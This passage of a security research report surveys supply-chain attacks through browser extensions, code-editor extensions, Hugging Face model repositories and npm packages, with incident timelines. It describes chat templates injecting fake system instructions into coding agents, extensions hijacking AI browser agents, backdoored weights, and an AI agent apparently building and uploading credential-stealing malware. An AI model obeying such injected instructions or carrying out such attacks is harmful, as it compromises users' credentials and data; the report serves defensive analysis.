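Urban VPN Proxy is a free extension that hides a user's internet address by sending traffic through another server. Koi Security found that it had over six million Chrome users, an average rating of 4.7 stars and a "Featured" badge. On 9 July 2025 its publisher released version 5.5.0, which collected users' conversations with AI chatbots by default. Browsers installed the update automatically. The collection became public in mid-December, according to the date on the OECD's AI incident database entry, *Urban VPN Chrome Extension Secretly Harvests Millions of AI Chatbot Conversations* (2025).

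The sidebars read the finished page, but Urban VPN intercepted messages earlier. It added a script to the chatbot's page that replaced the functions the page uses to send and receive data, so every message passed through the extension's code first. The extension sent the prompts and answers to Urban VPN's servers, even when the user had turned the VPN off. Koi mentions ten AI services but names only eight, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. G DATA examined a later version of the extension and listed the same eight.

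The publisher advertised an "AI protection" feature that warned people against sharing personal data with chatbots. Turning the feature off did not stop the data collection. Users could stop it only by removing the extension.

For people who installed Urban VPN before July 2025, its data collection had the same effect as a malicious update, because a product they trusted began to take private conversations they had no reason to think it could see. Some people would call this a privacy scandal rather than an attack, since nobody broke into the extension. Its publisher, which is affiliated with the data broker BiScience, disclosed in its privacy policy that it collected AI prompts and shared them for "marketing analytics purposes". But according to Koi, the earlier users never saw the new consent notice, and the publisher declared on the store page that it did not sell data to third parties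 outside approved uses.

Koi found the same code in seven other listings from this publisher, including an ad blocker, and put the total at over eight million users. That count is again an upper limit on the number of victims.

A careful person might have avoided the fake sidebars by checking who published them. But Urban VPN's users had installed the product they intended to, from its real publisher, and an expert who read all of its code before July 2025 would have found nothing that collected AI conversations. Its many good reviews didn't help either, since they could have been about earlier versions. Attackers can also publish a fake product and add malicious code in a later update. Seetharam and colleagues compared successive versions of a fake DeepSeek assistant and found that the first two were harmless. The update that added the malicious code also reshuffled an 8,000-line script,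 which made the change hard to spot.

### A hijacked account and a six-year wait

Cyberhaven sells software, including a browser extension, that stops employees from leaking company data. On 24 December 2024, one of its own employees received a phishing email aimed at developers of Chrome extensions. According to Cyberhaven (2024), a link in the email led to a genuine Google page, where the employee approved an app named "Privacy Policy Extension". The approval let the attacker publish in the Chrome Web Store on Cyberhaven's behalf. The employee had two-factor login, but Google did not ask for the second factor, and the attacker never needed the password.

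The attacker added malicious code to a copy of the real extension and uploaded it, and it passed the store's review. Cyberhaven detected the compromise late on 25 December, according to Neowin. It then released a clean version through the same automatic updates that had delivered the malicious one.

The payload targeted people who manage advertising on Facebook. It collected their access tokens, account details and cookies, which are small files that keep a browser logged in. It also looked for a type of image that Cyberhaven believes could have helped the attacker get past Facebook's login checks.

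Cyberhaven was not the only target. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) first warned of 16 hijacked extensions with over 600,000 users, then raised its figures to at least 36 extensions and about 2.6 million users. The number of victims could be far lower than the number of users. Cyberhaven's instructions for checking a computer describe three possible outcomes. In the first, the malicious version failed to contact the attacker's server. In the second, it received orders, but the user did not visit a targeted site. Only in the third is there a record suggesting that data left the computer.

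The group that researchers call ShadyPanda used its own extensions instead of hijacking other publishers'. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*, five extensions, including one named Clean Master, worked normally from 2018 until mid-2024, when an update made them download and run new code every hour. After that, the publisher could change what the extensions did without submitting anything to the store.

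The documented six-year wait applies only to those five extensions, which had about 300,000 users. According to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), the other four million people in the headline figure used five Microsoft Edge extensions from the same publisher, one of which, WeTab, had three million downloads. Information Age reports that the Edge extensions were still recording every page visited, search and mouse click on 1 December 2025.

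Koi researcher Tuval Admoni describes those years as a deliberate effort to build trust. That may be right, but an honest developer who turned dishonest in 2024, or sold the extensions to someone dishonest, would have left a similar history. In either case, the extensions' six-year clean record did not protect users from the next update.

### Code editors

GlassWorm, which researchers first reported in October 2025, is a worm that spreads through code-editor extensions. It mainly uses Open VSX, a public registry of extensions for VS Code and similar editors. According to SC Media's *GlassWorm attackers activate new 'sleeper' extensions on Open VSX*, it steals cryptocurrency and credentials for Open VSX, GitHub and npm, then uses the stolen credentials to publish more infected extensions. Shai-Hulud spreads among npm packages in much the same way. ThaiCERT's *GlassWorm Returns with Over 24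 Malicious Extensions Targeting Developers* describes how GlassWorm's operators also control it through the Solana blockchain. ChainDrop's operators did something similar with Ethereum the following year.

The campaign has continued despite takedowns. In late November 2025 its operators published about two dozen imitations of popular developer tools, some in Microsoft's marketplace. PCrisk's *Glassworm's Resurfaced In A Third Wave* describes how the operators delivered the malware in later updates and inflated download counts so that the fakes would appear next to the real tools in search results.

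A further wave began at the end of January 2026. According to a summary on daily.dev, the attackers published at least 72 extensions, which looked clean at first. Later updates made them require another extension that contained the malware, and the editor fetched it automatically. Anyone who inspected only the extension they had chosen would have found no malware. In April, Socket found 73 more extensions that it linked to the campaign. Only six had started to deliver malware, so the other 67 are evidence only that the attackers were preparing.

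Another GlassWorm extension was a fake version of the coding tool WakaTime. It searched the computer for every editor compatible with VS Code, including the AI-focused editors Cursor and Windsurf, and installed a second malicious extension in each. According to a daily.dev summary of Aikido's findings, the attack also installed a malicious Chrome extension. Removing the original extension would not have removed the others.

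GlassWorm had real victims. Koi recovered data from the attackers' servers, which according to ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* pointed to victims on several continents, including government bodies in the Middle East. That data is much stronger evidence than download counts, which the attackers may have inflated.

GlassWorm's operators have so far used coding agents mostly as bait. Some of the extensions from early 2026 posed as Claude Code and Codex, and the tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace that October also used Claude Code's name. But the reports describe the theft of credentials and cryptocurrency that developers already had before they used agents. An editor extension could also alter the instruction files that an agent reads, as some of the malicious packages did, but the GlassWorm reports contain little evidence that its operators have tried this.

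### Measurements of the Chrome Web Store

Case reports cannot show how common malicious extensions are. Two academic studies give a better indication, because they collected extensions from the Chrome Web Store over several years, along with Google's stated reasons for removing some of them. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) found only 5,647 with Google's malware label, although it collected extensions over a longer period.

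Neither total is precise, partly because Google's labels are inconsistent. Moreno and colleagues found large groups of nearly identical wallpaper extensions, some of which Google had labelled as malware and others as minor policy violations. They checked a sample by hand and found no meaningful difference in behaviour.

The researchers also grouped extensions that behaved alike. In groups with at least one extension Google had taken down, 86% of the extensions had appeared after a similar one that Google removed. Google was evidently poor at recognising repeat submissions, though much of this activity was spam rather than theft. The malware stayed in the store for a median of 282 days.

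Moreno and colleagues report that antivirus engines detected just 1% of the extensions that Google called malware. The figure is that low mostly because 95% of the files had never been submitted to VirusTotal, the service they checked, which runs files through many antivirus engines. Engines flagged 83 of the roughly 270 files that had been submitted, or about 31%, which is still a poor result.

Hsu and colleagues estimate that malicious extensions had 280 million users over about three years. Google responded that fewer than 1% of extensions contain malware, according to Techzine's *'Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store'*. Both could be true, since a few popular extensions can account for most users.

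Google told Hsu and colleagues that the Chrome Web Store's "users" figure is the number of Chrome browsers with the extension that contacted Google's update servers in the past seven days. The figure should therefore be an upper limit on victims in a single week. Over a long campaign, some users leave and others arrive, so the total number who ever had the extension could be higher than the figure at any one time.

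User counts can also be fake. Moreno and colleagues describe one group of new-tab extensions whose user count passed 150 million within two months. That would be almost a tenth of the 1.6 billion users that Hsu and colleagues give for all Chrome extensions combined, so it seems more likely that somebody inflated the count.

Seetharam and colleagues provide the best measurement of malicious extensions among those that mention AI. They screened 5,551 extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions, and found 154 (2.8%) that were malicious and previously unreported. They did not screen a comparison group without such words, so the result does not show that AI extensions are more dangerous. When they added 187 malicious extensions from earlier public reports, only 29 of the combined 341 were about generative AI.

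Some of their classifications are also debatable. Supersonic AI, an email assistant with 26 users, sent the text of emails, including one with a login code, to an outside server. A legitimate assistant that generates summaries and replies on its publisher's server would also have to send emails there. The paper shows convincingly that private text left the browser, but gives much less evidence of what the publisher did with it.

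### Old methods, more valuable data

People were abusing extensions in these ways long before AI chatbots became popular. Seetharam and colleagues cite DataSpii, a 2019 case in which extensions leaked the browsing histories of millions of people, and The Great Suspender, a popular extension whose buyer added malicious code. BiScience was already collecting browsing histories before Urban VPN began to take conversations. The recent cases show attackers using extensions to take a new kind of data, but they are weak evidence that attackers have moved to a new carrier.

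AI conversations are more valuable to a thief than most of what a browser used to show. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) notes that people type short queries into search engines but describe medical symptoms, legal problems and personal circumstances to chatbots in detail. Seetharam and colleagues found an extension that posed as the AI search service Perplexity and sent users' questions through an outside server before passing them on to the real site. Older extensions had redirected searches in the same way, but this one could collect whole prompts.

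Publishers who aren't malicious also collect such data. According to *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an earlier audit by Vekaria and colleagues found generative AI extensions sharing prompts and page content with third-party trackers. This makes malicious extensions harder to detect, because a scanner that flagged every extension sending prompts elsewhere would also flag products people chose to use.

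Thefts of this kind continued in the second half of 2026. In July, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reported that an extension named Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, with about 100,000 users, was taking conversations from nine AI platforms. Unit 42 had earlier found a job-application assistant that sent its developer users' API keys for OpenAI, Gemini and Claude. In August, Zanki's *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (2026) described extensions that stole credentials and emptied cryptocurrency wallets. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) reported that these extensions had 80,000 users in total.

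AI agents that operate the browser may bring a more fundamental change, because they can download an extension without any person deciding to trust it. Microsoft observed some AI-driven browsers doing this with the fake sidebars, apparently because the names and descriptions were convincing, but it did not report how often this happened.

Extensions may also be able to control AI browser agents. In September 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Claude in Chrome. It needed the permissions that people usually give an ad blocker, according to Loupia (2026) in *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes an experimental extension that could interfere with people's use of ChatGPT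 while requesting far less access than some popular AI extensions. Both are researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks on real users. If attackers adopt the BragJack method, an extension that could previously only copy a conversation might get the user's agent to act on it.

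## Case reports from model hubs

People who download AI models often run them on servers that have expensive graphics chips and hold credentials for a company's cloud accounts. This makes model hubs, the sites that host the models, an attractive place to plant malware. The best documented cases come from Hugging Face. Each model there has its own repository, a folder that can hold weights, settings, documentation and scripts. Strangers can upload a repository as easily as a well-known company can.

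### How opening a pickle file runs a program

Inside a running program, a model is a set of objects, such as layers that each hold large tables of numbers. To save the model, the program must write these objects to a file so that another program can rebuild them. Pickle does this by writing a list of instructions. For one layer, the instructions might be to read the numbers, find the function that creates that type of layer, call it with those numbers, and attach the result to the rest of the model.

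Pickle files contain function calls because pickle can save almost any kind of Python object, and Python can rebuild many of them only by calling a function. But an instruction can also call a function unrelated to models, including one that passes commands to the operating system. An attacker only has to add such an instruction to the file. When someone opens the file, Python carries out the instruction and may then rebuild a working model, so the victim notices nothing.

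ReversingLabs, a software security firm, explains that Python follows the file's instructions one by one as it reads them. Python does not check the whole file first, so a payload near the beginning runs even if the rest of the file is damaged and the model never loads.

Hugging Face has described three options for dealing with pickle: ban it, do nothing, or find a middle way that makes it as safe as possible. It chose the third and scans uploaded files. PyTorch, which many developers use to build and load models, has become stricter. The default setting in versions 2.6 and later blocked the malicious pickles in a November 2026 attack, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

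### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A safetensors file lists the name and size of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions, so the program that reads it has no function to call. The format also leaves no room for a hidden attachment. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader rejects a file if the listed tables don't fill it exactly.

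Some repositories contain Python scripts that the model needs in addition to its weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs those scripts if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. The scripts can do anything a pickle payload can. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice across several hubs, including Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope.

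Configuration files are another risk. They hold a model's settings and can also direct the loader to a script, which should be harmless when trust_remote_code is off. *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a configuration file run an attacker's code even with that setting off. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. Someone using one of those versions could have run malware by loading a model, even with remote code turned off and weights in the safetensors format.

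Most chat models come with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. A malicious template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Changing a model's file format doesn't change its behaviour, so any backdoor in the weights remains.

### Malicious pickles on Hugging Face

In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two Hugging Face models whose pickle files opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. The scanner checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, and these pickles became invalid shortly after the payload. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner to handle broken files.

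The two models were probably trials. Neither imitated a popular model, and one repository's name was a long row of zeros. The attacker had also compressed the files in a way that PyTorch's standard loading function could not open, so anyone who tried to load them normally would have got an error message and not been infected. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept, and did not report any victims.

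The files described in *From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7, were closer to a usable attack. Loading one in PyTorch downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote control of a Linux computer. In one case the program came from the same Hugging Face account as the model file, so the download would have looked like ordinary traffic to a site that AI developers use regularly. Two of the files were 495 bytes long, far too small to contain a useful model. Hugging Face was already displaying a warning about the files, and Rapid7 names no victims.

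Similar uploads continued in 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that claimed to offer Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but held only a 10-kilobyte malicious pickle. It had 108 downloads in three days, and no scanner on the site had flagged it. In May, Ali found a repository whose pickles read sensitive files and contacted outside servers (*Malicious ML Model Report*, 2026). Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe but left it available. The warning may deter a person browsing the site, but an automated system that fetches models by name may never show it to anyone.

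### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In May 2026 a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model became the top trending repository on Hugging Face. An account called Open-OSS had posted it under the same name, with almost the same description. The main difference was that the fake's instructions included running a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the primary report on the case, the script first printed made-up training output to look like a genuine model loader. It then fetched commands from a public text-sharing site, which let the attacker change the payload without changing the repository.

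On Windows, the script delivered an infostealer that stole saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts, and credentials for file servers. It also took screenshots. On Mac and Linux computers, the script failed silently.

The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, called these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, either a first and last name with three digits or an adjective and a noun with four digits. Real users are unlikely to have chosen such similar names.

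HiddenLayer's direct evidence concerns the likes, and it published no comparable analysis of the downloads. Still, the download count is implausible, because it averages nearly four downloads a second for a repository that was unknown the day before. It would also have been easy to fake. A 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, even a request for a file's details that doesn't download the file. By default, it counts requests for the small configuration file. Hugging Face's newer documentation adds that the site does not remove repeat downloads by the same user. A short program on one computer could therefore have produced much of the total.

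HiddenLayer warned in its first advisory, on the day of the discovery, that the download count may have been inflated. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the warning in *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, but TechRadar reported in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had reached "more than 240,000 computers". The evidence doesn't support that. Even a genuine download would have done nothing until the user ran the script on a Windows machine. The number of victims is unknown but is probably a small fraction of the download count.

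The fake numbers took the repository to the top of the trending list, where real people could find it. GlassWorm's operators also inflated download counts to gain visibility.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, uploaded on 24 April, with a nearly identical script. Their names referred to popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. One of the attacker's servers had also hosted malware that contacted a server known from an attack that used a lookalike npm package. HiddenLayer considers the two campaigns "possibly linked". If they are, the same people were using both a model hub and a package registry, which is more consistent with attackers adding model hubs to their targets than with them moving away from package registries.

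### Scripts, miners and chat templates

In September 2026, attackers began imitating small test versions of Qwen2 to get access to the graphics chips of people who run models on their own servers. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. If a user allowed remote code to run, a script installed a cryptominer, which uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. After Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

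The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, had not flagged it. The attacker's earnings and the mining activity are better evidence than the download count that the campaign had victims. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, which looks small beside the number of downloads. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had intervened.

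According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX carried out an attack on 24 November, in which it built, uploaded and tested a fake Llama model that stole credentials. The agent's first test infected its own machine and posted its API key and database password to Hugging Face. It uploaded a second model five hours later, this time without weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of an outside victim. The person directing the agent has not been identified.

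Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or similar versions of well-known models. An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them with a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file ignored by programs that run models. On 26 November the attacker changed the chat templates so that each model began every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan if the user copied and ran it. Earlier downloads contained the trojan but nothing to launch it, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

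The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted coding agents. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. It is not known what the script did, because Düzgün could not obtain a copy.

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title is again a download count, as his own text shows. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected and that loading a Mir2k model was harmless in itself. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found that Ollama, another site that distributes models, still offered an exact copy of one of the timdedid files.

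### Model-name reuse

Attackers may not need to attract users to a new repository if they can take over a name that people already use. Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name followed by its model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name again. The new owner could then upload a model under the old model name, and every program that still used that name would download the new owner's files.

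Whether anyone notices this depends on what happened to the original model. If the model disappeared with the account, programs that rely on it stop working, and somebody will probably investigate. The danger is greater if the organisation first transferred its models to another account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update their code. Once an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model there, the redirect ends and programs load the attacker's files instead, without any interruption.

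Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 found that two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, offered models from Hugging Face whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, and deployed it through the service's catalogue. In both cases they gained access to the environment that ran the model. On Google's service, this was a container with limited access, so they had not broken into Google's wider systems. They removed the payloads afterwards.

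A customer of these services might never have visited Hugging Face and could reasonably have assumed that Google or Microsoft had vetted the model. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered vulnerable models. The researchers found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared and blocking their deployment. Developers can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a model, because an attacker's new repository would not contain it.

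The researchers carried out these takeovers themselves as demonstrations, and they report no criminal use of the method. As in the sale of QuickLens, an outsider gains control of something people already trust, but here the attacker pays nothing and the previous owner may not know.

Breaking into the hub itself would be even more powerful, because an attacker could alter popular models under their real names. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in 2026, which it attributed to an autonomous AI agent. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models or its software supply chain.

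### Have criminals used backdoored weights?

All of the malicious uploads described here were ordinary malware delivered in or beside a model file. The harmful part was code in a pickle, a script, a program attached to the weights, or text in a template. In several cases there were no usable weights, and the attack worked just as well without them. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a case even further removed from AI, in which a malicious npm package used Hugging Face only to host malware and store stolen data.

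The wording of some reports blurs the difference between tampered code and poisoned weights. Rapid7 calls the files it describes "backdoored" because they let an intruder into the computer, but nobody had trained hidden behaviour into a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats the two as separate threats.

The timdedid models come closest to a true backdoor, since they behaved normally until a particular phrase appeared. But the instruction was in the chat template, where anyone can read it. Düzgün released a tool that rebuilds such files with a clean template and leaves the weights unchanged, which would not have helped if the behaviour had been in the weights.

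A web search for confirmed criminal use of backdoored weights found no cases, only researchers' demonstrations, detection tools and more ordinary kinds of malware. One search could easily miss a case, particularly one reported only in the news or under another name, but security firms would probably have publicized the first confirmed attack of this kind.

Some sources present demonstrations in ways that give the impression such attacks have already occurred. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that it "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which the creators uploaded to a public hub a model that gave false information. AISLE sells a security product that it promotes as resilient to backdoored models. The real-world material in Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* also consists of demonstrations,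 and *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presents a coding model that its author backdoored himself.

The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) describes thousands of open models, some with their safety features removed, that criminals use for scams and phishing. These scams harm the people they target, not the people who installed the models.

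The lack of confirmed cases has two plausible explanations. The first is that criminals may not need backdoored weights. A script that steals passwords is cheap and works on any suitable computer, whereas a backdoor requires training a model that people want, then waiting for someone to connect it to tools worth abusing. The second is that such attacks may have happened without anyone noticing. Microsoft points out that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a victim whose agent leaked a token might blame a bug, a prompt injection or a stolen password before suspecting the weights. The first explanation is more likely for now because ordinary malware is so cheap, but case reports cannot rule out the second.

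## Incident timelines and the speed of attacks

The claim that attacks are getting faster can refer to any of four intervals, and an attack can be quick in one and slow in another. Preparation lasts from the attacker's first step to the release of the malicious version. Spread is the time from the first victim to others. The third interval is the delay between installation and the start of theft, which may be zero. The exposure window lasts from the release until someone discovers the attack and the registry removes the item.

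These intervals vary independently. The SolarWinds intruders prepared for more than a year and then went undiscovered for about ten months. In March 2026 attackers took over axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send web requests, and made it depend on a malicious package. *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack Analysis* (Maniar, 2026) reports that the attackers published a harmless version of that package 18 hours beforehand so that it wouldn't look brand new. The security site rfxn reports that users raised the alarm at around 02:00 UTC on 31 March and that the malicious axios versions were gone by 03:29.

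MALFEX, a set of npm packages that infect Windows computers, is at the other extreme. According to The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026), one person appears to have published 12 packages since August 2023, eight of them malicious. The first news report of the findings was Ahmed's *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data* (2026), published on 30 September 2026.

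### ChainDrop, minute by minute

ChainDrop has an unusually precise timeline because GitHub and npm timestamp almost all activity on them. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) places the earliest known malicious change to keyv's source code at 09:02 UTC on 4 August. At 09:08 someone used the maintainer's account to post a warning that automated changes had added unexpected code and that nobody should publish the project until it had been investigated. The malicious version still appeared on npm at 09:35. Nine related packages followed between 10:09 and 10:14.

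The visible preparation took 33 minutes. Before that, the attackers had to write the payload and get into the account, but nobody has dated either step.

Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) shows that the first reports appeared on GitHub at 09:49, 14 minutes after the malicious release, and that a security researcher warned the public at 10:18. npm took down the first malicious version at 10:39, but at 11:16 it still offered eight of the 11 malicious versions Snyk had found, including keyv's, by default. One of the 11 came out ten minutes after the public warning. The keyv entry in OSV's public malware database, *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), dates from 11:19, so a scanner that relied on it would have missed the malicious keyv release for an hour and 44 minutes.

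By then the worm was spreading through other people's packages. *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026) reports 1,136 malicious versions as of 18:00 UTC, an average of more than two new versions a minute since the keyv release.

None of these reports measures how long the theft took. Datadog found that on a developer's own computer the payload moved into the background, where it could keep running after installation finished. But it started during installation, so the first victims may well have lost their tokens before anyone posted a report.

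### Times across the carriers

The table covers 14 of the incidents with usable dates. The times for typo-crypto, a little-used npm package, come from AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*. MeriTalk dates it to 29 July 2026, and Amazon revised it on 11 August. The table has no column for spread because ChainDrop is the only one of the 14 that researchers saw copying itself.

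| Incident | Carrier | Preparation | When theft could begin | Release to discovery or removal | Source of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | Installer | Unknown | When the user ran the tool | Four weeks | Cisco Talos |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Update | At least 13 months | Later, at chosen customers | About ten months | SolarWinds |
| MALFEX, from 2023 | Packages | Unknown | During installation, for the main package | Over two years for the main package | The Hacker News |
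| ShadyPanda's five older extensions, 2024 | Browser extensions | About six years of normal operation | Within an hour of new orders | About a year and a half | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Cyberhaven, 2024 | Browser extension | Under two days from the phishing email | On a visit to a targeted site | Under two days | Cyberhaven |
| typo-crypto, 2025 | Package | Unknown | Only after one particular input | Between nine and 17 months | AWS |
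| Urban VPN, 2025 | Browser extension | Unknown | At the next chatbot conversation | About five months | Koi Security, OECD |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | MCP server | Two days of harmless versions | With the first email | About a week | Cybersecurity Help, ThaiCERT |
| ClawHub, 2026 | Skills | Unknown | When the user ran the false prerequisite | Up to about two weeks for most | Koi Security, VPNCentral |
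| axios, March 2026 | Package | At least 18 hours | During installation | Under three and a half hours | Maniar, rfxn |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Model repository | Unknown | When the user ran the script | Under 18 hours | HiddenLayer |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Packages | 33 minutes visible | During installation | 14 minutes to discovery; over 100 to keyv's removal | Datadog Security Labs, Snyk |
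| MemOS, September 2026 | Memory library | Unknown | At agent start, memory recall or import | Same day to discovery; removal time unknown | 林 |
| Claude Code copy, October 2026 | Code-editor extension | Unknown | Unknown | About 11 hours | *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* |

Packages had both the fastest and the slowest discovery, and discovery times for browser extensions ranged from two days to a year and a half, so the carriers can't be sorted into a fast group and a slow one. Attacks through skills, models and agent tools were discovered faster than the SolarWinds attack but slower than the axios one.

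林 reports that the malicious MemOS versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September. The exposure window could have been longer than those three and a half hours, because a version stays available until somebody removes it.

The table also makes recent attacks look shorter than they are. An attack that began in September 2026 could appear in the table only if someone discovered it within about three months. If an attack like MALFEX started that month and lasts as long, it will become public in 2029. The short windows of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that attacks now end sooner.

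Payloads in ordinary packages often had the earliest opportunity to steal, because they could run during installation, while several of the newer attacks had to wait for the user to do something. But packages that ran at installation didn't always steal anything then. Microsoft (2026) describes 33 malicious npm packages that ran at installation but only profiled the developer's computer, which would have let the attackers choose their targets later.

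### Why MALFEX lasted for years

Popularity partly explains why MALFEX lasted longer than the attacks that ended within hours. One MALFEX package, function-flag, accounts for 37,419 of the campaign's 40,767 downloads. It has averaged fewer than 50 downloads a day since it appeared on npm in July 2024, and some of those probably came from automated systems. By Raj's figures, keyv normally gets as many downloads in about two and a half minutes as function-flag has had in total. A popular package has more users who might notice something odd, and security firms have more reason to check each release.

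Stealth explains much less. function-flag ran its payload from an installation script, one of the first places scanners check. Its public description credited the "Malfex team" and named the team's owner. Apparently nobody able to recognise the malware had looked closely, or nobody had put the clues together.

The campaign continued after it was discovered. Three of the eight malicious packages were still available on 7 October, a week after Ahmed's article. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that security advisories, which many scanners depend on, did not cover all of the packages. Later that month, The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) described another package linked to the campaign.

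An attack that spreads widely is also likely to end sooner, because each infected package gives someone another chance to notice it. ChainDrop infected hundreds in a day. But the malicious MemOS release was found on the day it came out, with no sign that it had spread. Altering an established project may be enough to get an attack caught quickly, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one. Snyk did this with keyv and found that only three files differed from the previous test release. MALFEX's own packages had no trusted earlier version to compare them with.

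Amazon attributes the attacks on both typo-crypto and axios to one North Korean group, with medium confidence. The group altered typo-crypto in March 2025, and the malware went unreported until 2026. Its axios versions lasted less than three and a half hours. The registry was the same and the attacker probably was too, which suggests that the target and the payload explain the difference in duration. This comparison can't separate their effects, because typo-crypto had few downloads and its payload also stayed inactive until it received a particular input.

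Attacks through older channels, such as software installers, can also be hard to detect. *When Trust Becomes the Attack Vector* (Jamodkar, 2026) describes how attackers used the official download site of the text editor EmEditor to give a trojaned installer only to selected visitors. A researcher who downloaded the program to check it might have received the clean version.

Popularity doesn't guarantee quick discovery. Urban VPN had over six million Chrome users and still collected conversations for about five months. Several security firms check new npm releases automatically, often within minutes, and the slow discovery of Urban VPN suggests that fewer people were checking updates to browser extensions. If so, the speed of discovery depends more on how many people examine the software than on how many use it.

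### Automatic republication and automatic updates

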